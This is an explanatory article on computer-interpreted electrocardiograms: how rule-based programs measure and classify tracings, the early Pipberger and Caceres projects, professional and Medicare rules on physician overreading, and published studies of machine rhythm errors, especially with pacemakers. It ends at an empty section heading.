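# Computer-interpreted electrocardiograms and the physician's overread

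## How a computer reads an electrocardiogram, and what an overread is

An electrocardiogram (ECG) is a recording of the heart's electrical activity, taken through electrodes on the skin. Since about 1960, engineers and physicians have written programs that measure this recording and turn the measurements into a diagnosis, and most ECG machines on sale today can print one within seconds. The printed text, such as "atrial fibrillation" or "normal sinus rhythm", is called the machine statement. A physician then reviews it and confirms or changes it, which is called the overread. Programs make mistakes, particularly about the heart's rhythm, so the value of the overread depends on whether the physician would notice them.

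### The signal

A heartbeat starts in the sinoatrial node, the heart's natural pacemaker. The impulse spreads through the atria (the upper chambers), slows at the atrioventricular node, and then runs quickly through the ventricles, the lower chambers that pump blood into the arteries. On the tracing, the atria produce the P wave, a low, slow bump. The ventricles produce the QRS complex, a tall, narrow spike, and then the T wave as they recover electrically. Cardiologists also measure the time between these marks. The PR interval, from the start of the P wave to the start of the QRS complex, is the time the impulse takes to reach the ventricles. The QT interval, from the start of the QRS complex to the end of the T wave, covers the ventricles' activation and recovery.

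The standard recording uses ten electrodes to show this sequence in 12 leads, or views. The machine records the eight independent leads, I and II from the limbs and V1 to V6 from the chest, then computes the other four from I and II: III = II − I, aVR = −(I + II)/2, aVL = I − II/2 and aVF = II − I/2.

In normal sinus rhythm, a P wave precedes each QRS complex at a steady interval. In atrial fibrillation, a common irregular rhythm that raises the risk of stroke, the atria fire chaotically, a fine ripple replaces the P waves, and the QRS complexes come at uneven intervals. Telling rhythms apart therefore depends heavily on the atrial signal, which is the faintest of the three. Jenkins (1983), in *Automated Electrocardiography and Arrhythmia Monitoring*, traced most rhythm errors in early programs to missed P waves. Normal P waves are so small and slow that noise and baseline drift can mask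 them. Abnormal ones often coincide with a QRS complex or T wave, and then even a person measuring by hand cannot separate them. Nearly all the programs of the 1960s and early 1970s searched for P waves only where sinus rhythm would put them. Jenkins called this "mostly trivial and clinically uninteresting", because in the rhythms that matter the P waves occur elsewhere.

### From voltages to a printed statement

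*Recommendations for the standardization and interpretation of the electrocardiogram* (Kligfield, Gettes and colleagues, 2007) divides automated analysis into five steps: acquiring and filtering the signal, finding and sorting the beats, locating the start and end of each wave, measuring, and classifying. Rule-based programs classify using written criteria or statistical formulas, whereas newer neural-network programs learn to classify from labelled examples. GE Healthcare's *Marquette 12SL ECG Analysis Program Physician's Guide* (2019) describes one rule-based program, on the market since 1980, in enough detail to follow it from start to finish.

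The machine first digitises the signal by sampling each lead at least 500 times a second for ten seconds, which yields at least 5,000 numbers per lead. At 500 samples a second, the samples are two milliseconds apart. A pacemaker's pulse generally lasts less than half a millisecond, according to Kligfield and colleagues, so ordinary sampling can miss it. Many modern pulses are also too weak to recognise on a standard tracing. Some GE machines therefore run a parallel channel that samples 75,000 times a second only to find pacing pulses.

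The recording is then filtered, because breathing makes the baseline wander and muscle tremor and mains current add faster noise. A filter that keeps only frequencies between 1 and 30 hertz produces a steady, clean-looking tracing, but it distorts the waveforms too much for diagnosis. The GE program always analyses frequencies up to 150 hertz, whatever filter the operator has chosen for the printout, according to GE Healthcare's *Marquette 12SL ECG Analysis Program Statement of Validation and Accuracy* (2007). The program can therefore analyse noise that has been filtered out of the physician's printout. It also uses all ten seconds of every lead, whereas the standard printout shows two and a half.

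The program then finds the beats, and an error here affects every later step. It removes any pacing spikes, filters for the middle frequencies typical of a QRS complex, and adds up the result across all 12 leads. It counts a beat when the sum crosses a threshold. The threshold then rises for 200 milliseconds so that the following T wave does not count as another beat. The program stores the beat's shape as a template and groups later beats with it if they match. A beat that doesn't match starts a new group, which keeps extra ventricular beats separate from normal ones. The program calculates heart rate from the count. For example, eleven beats make ten intervals, and if those span eight seconds, the rate is 75 beats a minute.

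The program then chooses one group of beats to represent normal conduction. Any group of three or more beats can qualify. The choice depends on where in the conduction system the beats seem to originate, so the program does not necessarily choose the largest group. It aligns the chosen beats and takes the median voltage at each instant, which produces one clean composite beat for each lead. The median is less affected by outliers than the mean. In GE's example of five voltages, 0, 5, 10, 15 and 100, the single outlier raises the mean to 26, while the median is 10.

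On this composite, the program marks the start of the QRS complex, where the slope changes most abruptly, then its end, then the end of the T wave, and then searches for a P wave. The program measures each duration from the earliest deflection in any lead to the latest, so a person measuring a single lead may get a shorter figure. Some printed numbers also depend on the choice of formula. The QT interval varies with heart rate, so the program corrects it, by default with Bazett's formula, QTc = QT/√RR, where RR is the average time between beats in seconds. Fridericia's formula uses the cube root instead. At 100 beats a minute, a QT interval of 360 milliseconds becomes 465 with Bazett's formula and 427 with Fridericia's.

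All these values go into a table called the measurement matrix. The program applies the diagnostic criteria only to this table, so it does not recheck a doubtful P wave in the original signal, as a cardiologist can by looking at the tracing again.

The program analyzes rhythm separately, because averaging tends to remove any P wave that is not synchronized with the QRS complexes. It returns to the full ten-second recording, takes one limb lead and one chest lead, and subtracts the composite QRS complex and T wave from every beat. It then searches the remaining signal for atrial waves, including any that were hidden by a T wave. It gives each candidate a confidence score based on how closely it resembles the others, discards the implausible ones, and searches again with lower thresholds wherever a P wave seems to be missing. Jenkins credits the idea to Stark and colleagues, who described such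 a subtraction in 1966 but seem never to have published results. GE's program did not include a version until the late 1990s.

The rhythm logic then assigns the recording to one of six categories:

- artificial pacing
- atrial flutter, a fast and fairly regular atrial rhythm
- ectopic atrial rhythm, which starts in the atria but outside the sinoatrial node
- sinus rhythm
- junctional rhythm, which starts around the atrioventricular node
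- atrial fibrillation

A recording that fits none of them gets a vaguer label, at worst "undetermined rhythm". The program has to identify the rhythm before it analyzes shape, because the rhythm determines which other criteria apply. For instance, the program does not test a paced ventricular rhythm for a heart attack, so an undetected pacemaker can cause false statements later in the report as well as a wrong rhythm at the top.

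The program applies the shape criteria last. If a deflection in a particular lead exceeds a set height, the program may output "left ventricular hypertrophy", a thickening of the heart's main pumping chamber. The limits can differ by age and sex. The final report contains measurements, a rhythm statement, any statements about shape, and an overall verdict such as "abnormal ECG".

### Pipberger and Caceres

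Programs of this type descend from two rival projects in Washington, DC. Accounts of the field date its beginning to 1957 or about 1960, depending on which event the writer chooses. In 1957 the Veterans Administration set up a research programme in medical data processing under Hubert Pipberger. Rautaharju (2007), in *The birth of computerized electrocardiography*, records that Pipberger's group first described how to convert ECGs into digital form in 1959 and reported its first diagnostic results in 1961. Cesar Caceres began the competing project at the National Institutes of Health in 1959.

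In 1961, Pipberger's group tried only to separate normal ECGs from abnormal ones. They computed one quantity from each of 122 normal and 144 abnormal ECGs, the ventricular gradient, which expresses how far the QRS complex and T wave point the same way. A record counted as abnormal if its value fell outside the range of 95% of the normal group. Little of the procedure was automatic, since an operator watched an oscilloscope and triggered the conversion by hand when a clean beat was due. Even so, with these first published results, the group suggested limiting the physician's overread to records that the computer had classified as abnormal. Rautaharju (1999), in *The Birth of Automatic ECG Screening by Digital Electronic Computer*, judged this "hardly justifiable", since the method missed nearly 30% of the records with right ventricular hypertrophy and nearly 20% of those with left.

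The two projects disagreed about both the recording and the reasoning. Pipberger used three orthogonal leads, which capture the heart's electrical force along three perpendicular axes, and recorded them simultaneously. From these the later versions of the program calculated the probability of each diagnosis by Bayes' theorem:

P(Dᵢ | x) = πᵢ f(x | Dᵢ) / Σⱼ πⱼ f(x | Dⱼ)

Here x is the set of measurements, f(x | Dᵢ) is how typical those measurements are of patients with diagnosis Dᵢ, and πᵢ is how common the diagnosis is among the clinic's patients. The 1975 version used 66 measurements to assess seven categories, one of them "normal". Because πᵢ depends on the clinic, the same tracing could properly get different answers in a heart clinic and in a screening programme.

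Caceres kept the 12 leads that clinicians already used, processed them one at a time, and programmed the clinicians' own criteria. This kind of logic is a decision tree. The program prints a diagnosis if one measurement, or sometimes two, exceed their limits.

Neither program lasted. Cardiologists found it hard to accept diagnosis by Bayesian probability, and one of Pipberger's leads looked upside down to them. Another problem, described in *Automated ECG Interpretation* (Macfarlane and Kennedy, 2021), was that the probabilities had to sum to 1. If a patient's first ECG gave an old heart attack a probability of 0.9, and a later one added hypertrophy at 0.4, the heart attack's probability could then be at most 0.6, although nothing about it had changed. Caceres's program failed because finding waves reliably in one lead at a time proved close to impossible. Its successors kept the 12 leads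 and mostly kept the clinicians' criteria, but recorded several leads together, as Pipberger had done.

An overread does not catch a program's error when the physician applies the same rule as the program. Macfarlane and Kennedy give the example of a patient who has left ventricular hypertrophy on other evidence but a nearly normal ECG. A criteria-based program reports a normal ECG, the cardiologist agrees, and both miss the hypertrophy. In a European comparison of diagnostic programs published in 1991, the programs that used clinicians' criteria agreed better with cardiologists, while the statistical ones agreed better with the patients' documented clinical condition. Measured accuracy also depends on the reference diagnosis, which is the answer a study treats as true. For hypertrophy it can come from an ultrasound scan, while for rhythm it is usually another physician's reading of the ECG.

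### From the computer room to the bedside

Early programs ran on central computers, which received ECGs on magnetic tape or over a telephone line. At Glasgow Royal Infirmary in about 1971, one technician ran the tape recorder while a second watched the signal on an oscilloscope and started the conversion. Telemed, an American service bureau, received 12-lead ECGs from hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices and returned a computerised report within five minutes, with a physician's overread as an optional extra.

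Ray Bonner's team at IBM led the commercial development of 12-lead programs. Bonner's first program was written in the late 1960s with Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. When rhythms were hard to tell apart, it printed a list of the possibilities, with a note that choosing between them was "important but difficult" and advice to consult a cardiologist. A 1972 version read the rhythm separately in five sets of leads and took a majority vote. Bonner later built the program into a cart, the IBM 5880, that printed the tracing and the interpretation together. Hewlett-Packard (whose ECG business later went to Philips), Marquette (later part of GE) and Mortara also sold programs, and universities in Glasgow, Hannover and Rotterdam developed others that reached the market.

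The first interpreting carts were about as big as a washing machine, and one was advertised as giving an interpretation within minutes. Macfarlane and Kennedy doubt that this impressed anyone, since no cardiologist would wait minutes at a bedside for a second opinion. Marquette's MAC-II of 1982 cut the wait to under ten seconds.

Computer interpretation of ECGs became more common as it became more convenient. Jenkins puts the number of ECGs processed by computer in the United States at 200,000 in 1970 and more than 7 million in 1978. *Potential Benefits Of A Computer ECG Interpretation System For Primary Care Physicians* (Grauer, Kravitz and colleagues, 1989) cites an estimate that by 1983 computers processed 15% of the roughly 100 million ECGs recorded each year. *The Computerized ECG* (Smulyan, 2018) reports more than 100 million computerised interpretations a year.

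Faster analysis changed when physicians see the computer's interpretation. A physician who sends a tracing away for analysis can read it before the interpretation comes back, but a cart that prints both on one sheet provides the interpretation before the physician has read the tracing. Grauer and colleagues kept the older order in their experiment by blacking out the computer's statements on 115 ECGs until four physicians had written their own readings. They suspected that the physicians would have agreed with the statements more often if they had seen them from the start.

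One psychological effect at issue is anchoring, the influence of a first suggestion on a later judgement. The other is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output, or to stop looking because of it, when other evidence should prevail.

### Two readers, one report

The treating clinician, who ordered the ECG or is caring for the patient, usually sees the machine statement first and may have to act on it at once. Often someone else, a cardiologist, does the formal overread, working through reports in bulk, commonly hours or days later and without having met the patient. In some places the reviewer has not been a physician. In the early 1970s, for example, the Mayo Clinic, which was reportedly recording over 100,000 ECGs a year, trained experienced technicians who eventually reviewed the computer's reports on their own.

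*Computer-Interpreted Electrocardiograms* (Schläpfer and Wellens, 2017) warns that inexperienced physicians who order an ECG may miss a mistake by the computer and accept its diagnosis uncritically, and it calls confirmation by an experienced reader essential. GE Healthcare says its program cannot replace human interpretation because it will sometimes err and has no access to the patient's full clinical picture. A cardiologist with a queue of tracings is well placed to correct the errors but often lacks the clinical picture that the treating clinician has. The correction may also come after the patient has been treated.

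The printed report is marked "unconfirmed" until a physician signs it. The reviewer can confirm, edit or delete the machine's text. NewYork-Presbyterian describes overreading as physician checking to "verify or correct" the diagnosis. In one series of 4,297 recordings at that hospital, 13.2% of the computer's rhythm statements needed revision. The change of status shows that somebody acted, but a statement confirmed at a glance looks the same in the file as one confirmed after careful study. An overread is nominal when the hospital records it as done but the review has added little independent checking.

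Confirmed reports are used again after the physician signs them. Hewlett-Packard's system compared each new ECG with the patient's last confirmed one, so an uncorrected error could become the baseline for the next reading. GE tests changes to its program on large hospital archives of physician-confirmed ECGs, but acknowledges that such archives may have had "little quality control of the physician interpretation".

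Two easily confused rates describe the physician's work. The edit rate is the share of all machine reports that a physician changes. The correction rate is the share of wrong machine statements that a physician corrects. Suppose a program issues 1,000 reports, each with a single statement, and 100 are wrong. A physician changes 80 reports, correcting 60 that were wrong and altering 20 that were already right. The edit rate is 8% and the correction rate is 60%. Any hospital that keeps the original and final text can calculate its edit rate, but the correction rate requires a reference diagnosis for every tracing, including those whose reports nobody changed.

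## What guidelines, device labels and payment rules ask of the physician

Cardiology societies, device makers and Medicare (the US public insurance programme for people over 65 and some disabled people) all expect a physician to read an ECG after the computer has. Between them, the societies and Medicare list the skills required, call for written reports and set conditions for payment. None of the three groups sets a minimum correction rate.

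### The professional duty

One sentence in the 2007 recommendations of three cardiology societies sets out the American physician's duty. Kligfield and colleagues wrote that the computer's interpretation is an "adjunct to the electrocardiographer" and that "all computer-based reports require physician overreading". This requirement includes tracings that the computer classifies as normal, so it rules out the 1961 suggestion by Pipberger's group to show physicians only the abnormal ones. In a statement issued by NewYork-Presbyterian, Kligfield called the physician's check "mandatory".

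Kligfield and colleagues based the recommendation on accuracy. In the comparisons they reviewed, programs generally did worse than expert readers, but computer assistance improved the readings of less expert ones. This evidence supports an overread by an expert better than it supports an overread by any physician, since a less expert reader may be relying on the statement that needs checking. Yet the recommendation requires only that the reader be a physician, sets no deadline, and leaves open whether the physician should look at the tracing before reading the machine statement.

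Some errors occur during recording, and an overread may come too late to fix them. Misplaced chest electrodes can change the computer's diagnosis in up to 6% of recordings, according to Kligfield and colleagues, and swapped cables can mimic or hide signs of poor blood supply to the heart. A reviewing physician may recognise a swap, especially with an earlier ECG to compare, but other cases require a new recording. Under the 2007 recommendations, manufacturers should therefore build in a warning that reaches the person recording the ECG in time to correct the fault. Trained observers should also compare successive ECGs, even when the program has already done so. Manufacturers should document which measurements decide a complex diagnosis, which would let a physician check those measurements directly.

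*ACC/AHA clinical competence statement on electrocardiography and ambulatory electrocardiography* (Kadish, Buxton and colleagues, 2001) gives the American societies' view of who is competent to read electrocardiograms. The Alan E. Lindsay ECG Learning Center's *ACC/AHA Clinical Competence in ECG Diagnoses* reproduces the diagnoses that the statement treats as minimum knowledge. The list starts with the normal tracing, misplaced leads and artifact, ahead of the rhythms. The American College of Cardiology (ACC) expects practising cardiologists to identify arrhythmias and both normal and abnormal pacemaker function, and to consult a heart rhythm specialist for pacemaker tracings that need advanced interpretation.

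Little evidence supports such standards. Salerno, Alguire and Waxman (2003), in *Competency in interpretation of 12-lead electrocardiograms*, reviewed the literature from 1966 to 2002 and found that most proposed standards were based on consensus rather than on trials that followed patients. They found no evidence-based minimum number of readings for gaining or keeping competence. Even a well-founded competency standard would not ensure that each reading is correct, because a cardiologist who can recognise every rhythm on the list can still confirm a wrong computer statement at the end of a long queue.

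### The Japanese task force

Japanese cardiologists reached the same rule after collecting the machines' mistakes. *Expert consensus document on automated diagnosis of the electrocardiogram* (Katoh, Yashima and colleagues, 2021) calls overreading by expert physicians "essential", which is narrower than the American wording. Its only citation for that sentence is the 2017 review that warned of inexperienced physicians accepting the computer's diagnosis uncritically. That review notes that earlier publications had repeatedly recommended overreading. The documents therefore agree partly because one cites another.

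Over about six months in 2018, twelve members of the task force collected 1,524 ECGs on which they judged the machine's diagnosis inappropriate. Of these, 1,108 came from 50,000 consecutive ECGs recorded at medical check-ups, a rate of 2.2%. The members sorted the failures into overdiagnosis, underdiagnosis, inaccurate measurement, faulty diagnostic logic, misleading wording and a remaining category of trivial findings given too much emphasis.

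Overdiagnosis was the most common error. Among the 1,108 check-up errors, 29.3% were false or exaggerated reports of a heart attack. One machine reported an acute heart attack in a healthy 37-year-old man with no symptoms, probably because of a harmless variation common in young people. Katoh and colleagues suspect that designers set the criteria broadly for fear of missing something serious. Underdiagnoses were rarer but could do more harm. A machine read a 71-year-old man's atrial fibrillation as a regular rhythm with slow conduction, and he was told to come back in a year. A 50-year-old woman with dizziness and a ventricular rate of 35 beats a minute had complete heart block, in which no impulses pass from the atria to the ventricles, but the machine reported only first-degree block. She later received a pacemaker.

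The type of error also depended on the patients. Atrial fibrillation accounted for 54 of the 1,108 check-up errors, and in most of these the machine reported it when it was absent. In a cardiology clinic, 51 of 272 consecutive errors were cases of atrial fibrillation that the machine had missed. These are shares of the errors, not of all patients with the condition. A reviewer at a check-up centre therefore mostly has to remove false alarms, while a reviewer in a heart clinic has to notice what the machine missed.

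The 2.2% reflects how often physicians disagreed with the machine in a mostly healthy population, so it should be interpreted cautiously as a measure of safety. The 50,000 ECGs had already been overread, and the physicians' judgement determined which diagnoses counted as inappropriate. Any wrong statement they accepted was counted as correct.

Katoh and colleagues could often only guess why a machine had failed, because manufacturers do not disclose the details of their algorithms. Japanese physicians therefore have to check programs without the documentation that the American societies asked manufacturers in 2007 to supply.

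Manufacturers leave the final judgement to the physician. GE Healthcare, for example, warns that its program cannot replace human interpretation. With such a warning, the manufacturer instructs the buyer how to use the product and makes clear that the printed text is not a finished diagnosis. The warning is not evidence that a given hospital follows the instruction.

### How Medicare came to pay for the reading

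In the United States, physicians are also paid for reading ECGs. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, sets out its coverage rules for ECGs in *Electrocardiographic Services* (2004). Medicare covers their review and interpretation "only by a physician". It covers computer analysis on the same conditions as other ECG services, but the computer's output does not replace the physician's review and interpretation. For recordings from devices worn over 24 hours, the document describes the physician as interpreting "the computer-generated report", so the physician starts from the computer's summary.

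Payment for the reading has changed twice. Congress included a section on the interpretation of ECGs in its 1990 budget act, and under the fee schedule that began in 1992, Medicare folded the value of a reading into the fee for the patient's visit. In August 1993 Congress reversed this. The provision is still in force in the U.S. Code's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare*: Medicare must pay separately for interpreting an ECG that a physician performs or orders in connection with a visit, and must take the value of that work back out of the visit fee. The amount follows the general formula for physicians' services:

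payment = relative value × conversion factor × geographic adjustment

The relative value reflects the resources a type of service takes, the conversion factor turns it into dollars, and the geographic adjustment corrects for local costs. All three are set before the physician sees the tracing, and none depends on whether the reading is right.

Once the reading had its own fee, Medicare had to decide whom to pay when two physicians read the same ECG, as often happens in emergency departments. In a rule that took effect in January 1996, it chose to pay for the reading that contributed to the patient's diagnosis or treatment, whoever had made it. *CMS Final Rule on X-Ray/EKG Interpretations*, a copy kept by the American College of Emergency Physicians (ACEP), includes the objections and the agency's replies. Cardiologists argued that their training made them better readers, and the agency answered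 that it had no legal basis for refusing to pay a licensed physician who had performed a covered service. Palmetto GBA's *X-rays or EKGs Furnished to Emergency Room Patients* (2020), from one of the contractors that process Medicare claims, describes the intent as "to pay the interpretation used to diagnose and treat the patient".

The current claims manual, CMS (2025), keeps this policy in wording that dates from 2003. For an emergency patient's ECG, the contractor proceeds as follows:

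- If one claim arrives, the contractor presumes that the reading served the patient and pays for it, as long as the test was reasonable and necessary.
- If two physicians claim, the contractor generally pays the first bill. When it can tell that the treating physician's reading guided care, it pays that physician and recovers any money already paid for the later reading.
- If the specialist's reading reached the treating physician in time to guide care, even by word of mouth, the contractor pays the specialist.
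- It pays for both readings only in unusual circumstances, for example if the second one changes the diagnosis.

The first of these provisions largely undoes the test of timing, because in practice Medicare examines timing only when two physicians claim the same fee. In the manual's example, a physician reviews a patient's X-ray on January 1 before sending the patient home, and a radiologist bills for an interpretation dated January 3. If no other claim has come in, the contractor pays without having to find out whether the second reading was only quality control. The same section governs ECGs, so a cardiologist can be paid for confirming a machine statement two days after discharge if the emergency physician does not bill. In the 1990s, some radiologists asked the agency to accept any reading made within 12 to 24 hours. The agency refused, saying that a claims reviewer could not possibly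 judge timeliness in every case.

The fourth provision comes closest to rewarding a physician for catching an error, because it allows payment to a second reader who documents a changed diagnosis, but generally not to one who only agrees with the first. However, the contractor does not determine which reader was right.

Under Medicare's 1996 rule, a delayed overread that does not guide treatment may be an "official interpretation" done only for quality control and liability. Medicare then considers it a service to the hospital rather than to the patient, and expects the hospital to bear the cost, which Medicare takes into account in its payments to hospitals. Several commenters wanted the fee schedule to recognise both readings, either by splitting the fee or by creating separate billing codes for the urgent reading and the overread. The agency rejected the split because a contractor paying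 the first claim would not know whether a second was coming. It referred the proposal for separate codes to the panel that maintains the billing codes.

### A review or a report

Medicare pays a separate fee for reading an ECG only if the physician produces an "interpretation and report", a complete written account like one a specialist would prepare. It should address the findings, the relevant clinical issues and any earlier tracings available for comparison. If the physician looks at the ECG and just writes "EKG-normal" in the notes, CMS treats this as a "review", which the fee for the emergency visit already covers. ACEP advises its members that an interpretation and report may include the rhythm, rate, axis (the overall direction of the heart's electrical activity), intervals, abnormal segments and a comparison with earlier ECGs.

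This standard requires more than a signature, but the machine already prints much of the required content, sometimes including the comparison with the previous ECG. Only the clinical issues clearly require someone who knows the patient. A physician could therefore include most of the expected elements by accepting the machine's text, and the report might look much like one written from scratch. The manual's section on emergency ECGs does not cover whether a computer read the tracing first or whether the physician changed anything.

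The contractor normally pays without seeing the report. While the 1996 rule was being prepared, a contractor's medical director objected that nobody could tell from a claim whether the written interpretation existed. The agency replied that a physician who submits a claim is stating that it does. An auditor could later ask for the document, and its absence would be a clear violation. The physician meets the requirement for a written report even if the report repeats a machine's error.

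Still, there is a good case for such rules. They make a licensed, identifiable physician answerable for a diagnosis that would otherwise be attributed to a machine and its manufacturer. They also leave a written report in the patient's record, where a later reader can find a mistake, correct it and see who made it. Medicare favours paying for the reading that guided treatment, so the fee tends to go to the physician who can still act on an error. A rule to verify accuracy would require a reference diagnosis for each tracing, which would cost far more than the reading itself.

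A hospital could, however, have independent experts read the tracings from a sample of a few hundred confirmed reports each year, without seeing the machine statements, and calculate the correction rate. Neither the 2007 overreading recommendation nor Medicare's rules on coverage and emergency ECGs require this or include any other measure of how well physicians review.

Medicare's payment for newer software follows the same pattern. HeartSciences, which sells ECG software, announced in June 2026 that hospitals can bill Medicare for outpatient assessments made with assistive AI programs, such as one that looks for a weakly pumping heart in an ordinary 12-lead ECG. The company puts the national rate for 2026 at about $136 per assessment (Hodson, 2026) and cites it as a reason to expect growing revenue. Medicare pays this money to the hospital under the outpatient payment system, whereas the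 fee for an ordinary reading goes to the physician under the formula above, so the $136 does not pay for the physician's checking. The rate is also flat, so a hospital would receive the same amount whether its physician caught a wrong result or accepted it.

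## How often the machine statement is wrong

Most machine statements are right, mainly because most ECGs show sinus rhythm and programs recognise it well. In three hospital audits from the 2000s, cardiologists disagreed with the program on about 10% to 13% of tracings. The errors clustered in abnormal rhythms and in patients with pacemakers. In one audit, three-quarters of the rhythm statements on pacemaker tracings needed revision. A physician doing overreads therefore reads many correct statements in a row, and the errors tend to occur on tracings that people also find difficult.

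### Diagnoses that other tests can confirm

Catheterisation, blood enzymes or an autopsy can confirm an old heart attack or a thickened ventricle without the ECG, because both are changes in the heart muscle. Cardiologists define arrhythmias and conduction defects by criteria taken from the ECG itself (Kors, *Expert Knowledge for Computerized ECG Interpretation*, 1992). A program tested on rhythm statements is therefore judged against a cardiologist's reading, and can be marked wrong when the cardiologist made the error.

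The European project Common Standards for Quantitative Electrocardiography (CSE) tested how well programs detect changes in the heart muscle. In *The Diagnostic Performance of Computer-programs for the Interpretation of Electrocardiograms*, Willems, Abreulima and colleagues (1991) compared nine programs with eight cardiologists on ECGs from 1,220 people. Of these, 382 were controls, 291 had hypertrophy of one or both ventricles, 516 had had a heart attack, and 31 had both conditions. Corabian (2002) explains in *Accuracy and reliability of using computerized interpretation of electrocardiograms for routine examinations* that the organisers classified each person from clinical evidence other than the ECG, and that three cardiologists verified that evidence. The programs and the eight cardiologists received only the tracing and the person's age and sex.

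The median program classified 69.7% of the cases correctly and the median cardiologist 76.3%. The gap was wider for some conditions. The median program detected 58.8% of heart attacks in the inferior (lower) wall, and the median cardiologist detected 71.7%. For right ventricular hypertrophy, the figures were 31.8% and 46.6%. Many of the patients whom the cardiologists missed presumably had nearly normal tracings, in which case an overread could not have found the disease.

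The programs also differed a good deal, and the best nearly matched the most accurate cardiologists. Corabian gives the medians as 76.6% for the two statistical programs and 69.3% for the seven built on clinicians' criteria. When each cardiologist read 125 of the tracings again, they repeated their own diagnosis in 76.8% to 90.4% of cases. In a study that uses one cardiologist's reading as the reference, some of this inconsistency would count as computer error.

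CSE did not evaluate the programs' rhythm and conduction statements, and its organisers left out tracings with major conduction defects or poor technical quality. Most of the patients had a single disease, and they were not chosen at random. The cardiologists knew the make-up of the collection, which may have helped them, since a reader in a clinic doesn't know in advance which diagnoses are possible. The 6.6-point gap therefore describes how programs of about 1990 diagnosed old heart attacks and thickened ventricles, and it cannot be used to estimate how often a machine gets atrial fibrillation or a pacemaker wrong.

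### Seven programs on the same tracings

The next published direct comparison of programs on the market came nearly thirty years later. *Performance of seven ECG interpretation programs in identifying arrhythmia* (De Bie, Martignani and colleagues, 2020) did include rhythm. Manufacturers do not release their programs for tests on stored recordings, so the team converted digital ECGs back into voltages and played them into seven commercial electrocardiographs, as if a patient were attached. Each machine recorded each ECG three times. The rhythm test used 2,123 ECGs, most of them consecutive recordings from hospitals and acute-care centres in the United States, Italy and Australia. De Bie worked for Mortara, which made one of the seven programs, and the paper's results identify the programs only by letter.

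The team accepted a rhythm as correct when all seven programs agreed on it. Otherwise, a cardiologist read the tracing without seeing the programs' statements, and De Bie confirmed the reading or discussed it with the cardiologist until they agreed. To check the unanimous rhythms, reviewers read 282 of those tracings and found no errors. Of these, 141 were a random sample of the 1,645 tracings that all seven programs had called sinus rhythm. Finding no errors in 141 tracings is still compatible with a true error rate of up to about 2% (by the rule of thumb 3/n), so all seven programs might have wrongly called sinus rhythm on up to about 35 of the 1,645 tracings.

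The programs missed between 2.7% and 9.9% of cases of atrial fibrillation and atrial flutter, counted as one group, and between 30.5% and 55.9% of the other abnormal rhythms. Only 59 tracings fell into the second group. In 11 of the 242 tracings with an abnormal rhythm, at least one program printed "normal ECG" or a similar statement. All 11 were ectopic atrial or junctional rhythms with small or hard-to-detect P waves.

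The programs gave false alarms for atrial fibrillation or flutter in 0.7% to 4.4% of the roughly 1,940 tracings that showed neither. The highest rate amounts to about 85 false alarms. Only 183 tracings showed either rhythm, so even if that program had found them all, about a third of its reports of either rhythm (85 of 268) would have been wrong. The program with the lowest rate gave about 14 false alarms, which would be less than a tenth of its reports if it had also found all 183. False alarms and missed cases were both more common at heart rates of 100 or more beats a minute.

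De Bie and colleagues suggest that, for atrial fibrillation, a cardiologist might review only the tracings that the program flags. This resembles the 1961 proposal to show physicians only the abnormal ECGs, and it has the same drawback. With the miss rates in this study, 5 to 18 of the 183 patients would have had an arrhythmia that no physician was asked to look for. De Bie and colleagues were much less willing to rely on the programs for acute heart attacks and similar emergencies. Every program missed more than half of the tracings that at least two of three cardiologists wanted a physician to see at once. The most cautious cardiologist flagged about twice as many tracings as the least cautious.

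The comparison excluded patients with pacemakers. For them, the evidence comes mostly from hospitals that checked one program on their own patients.

### A good average and a bad subgroup

Poon, Okin and Kligfield (2005), in *Diagnostic performance of a computer-based ECG rhythm algorithm*, examined how the then-latest version of GE's 12SL program interpreted 4,297 consecutive ECGs at NewYork-Presbyterian. One of two experienced cardiologists overread each tracing, and the other reviewed it only if the first disagreed with the computer. A wrong statement that the first cardiologist accepted therefore counted as right, so the study probably undercounts errors somewhat.

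The cardiologists revised 565 rhythm statements, or 13.1% (the abstract gives 13.2%). Pacemaker patients supplied 343 of the tracings, and 258 of those needed revision. They made up 8.0% of the ECGs and 45.7% of the errors. Among the other 3,954 tracings, 307 needed revision, about half of them for the main rhythm and half for the description of extra beats. The overall rate is an average of two very different ones:

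overall error = (8.0% × 75.2%) + (92.0% × 7.8%) = 6.0% + 7.1% = 13.1%

Because the pacemaker group is small, the program's accuracy on it has little effect on the overall average. The program would have been right on 92.9% of all ECGs if it had read every pacemaker tracing correctly, and on 84.9% if it had read every one incorrectly. A hospital that knew only the overall figure could not tell whether its program could read a paced rhythm.

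Among the patients without pacemakers, 90.5% were in sinus rhythm, so a machine that printed "sinus rhythm" every time would have been right about nine times in ten. The actual program named the main rhythm correctly in 96.2%. It missed sinus rhythm in only 1.3% of the patients who had it, but it reported sinus rhythm in 9.9% of those who had another rhythm.

By these percentages, about 3,578 of the tracings showed sinus rhythm and 376 did not. The program printed "sinus rhythm" correctly on about 3,530 and wrongly on about 37, so the statement was right about 99% of the time. However, a physician who accepted it without looking at the tracing would miss about a tenth of the abnormal rhythms.

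Statements of atrial fibrillation were less dependable. The program missed 9.2% of the roughly 249 patients with atrial fibrillation and reported it in 1.1% of the rest. That comes to about 226 correct statements and 41 false ones, so about 15% of the statements were wrong. A false statement can lead a clinician to prescribe anticoagulants.

Shah and Rubin (2007), in *Errors in the computerized electrocardiogram interpretation of cardiac rhythm*, found the same contrast in 2,112 randomly selected ECGs that two experts overread. The computer was right about the rhythm in 88.0% of all tracings, 95.0% of those with sinus rhythm, and only 53.5% of the 359 with any other rhythm. It called about a third of the non-sinus tracings sinus, compared with a tenth in Poon and colleagues' study. Of the 254 tracings whose rhythm the computer got wrong, 137 also contained another major error, as one would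 expect given that the rhythm determines which other criteria apply.

*Common errors in computer electrocardiogram interpretation* (Guglin and Thatai, 2006) reports a study at an American veterans' hospital in which two cardiologists reread 2,072 ECGs for every kind of diagnosis. They disagreed significantly with the computer on 206, or 9.9%. Arrhythmias, conduction disorders and pacemakers accounted for 178 of these, while only 16 concerned acute heart attacks or poor blood supply to the heart. Error rates were high for some of the rarer, dangerous conditions, at 40.7% for acute heart attacks and 75.0% for the more severe blocks between the atria and ventricles. These conditions added few errors to the total because few patients had them.

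### Why programs miss pacemakers

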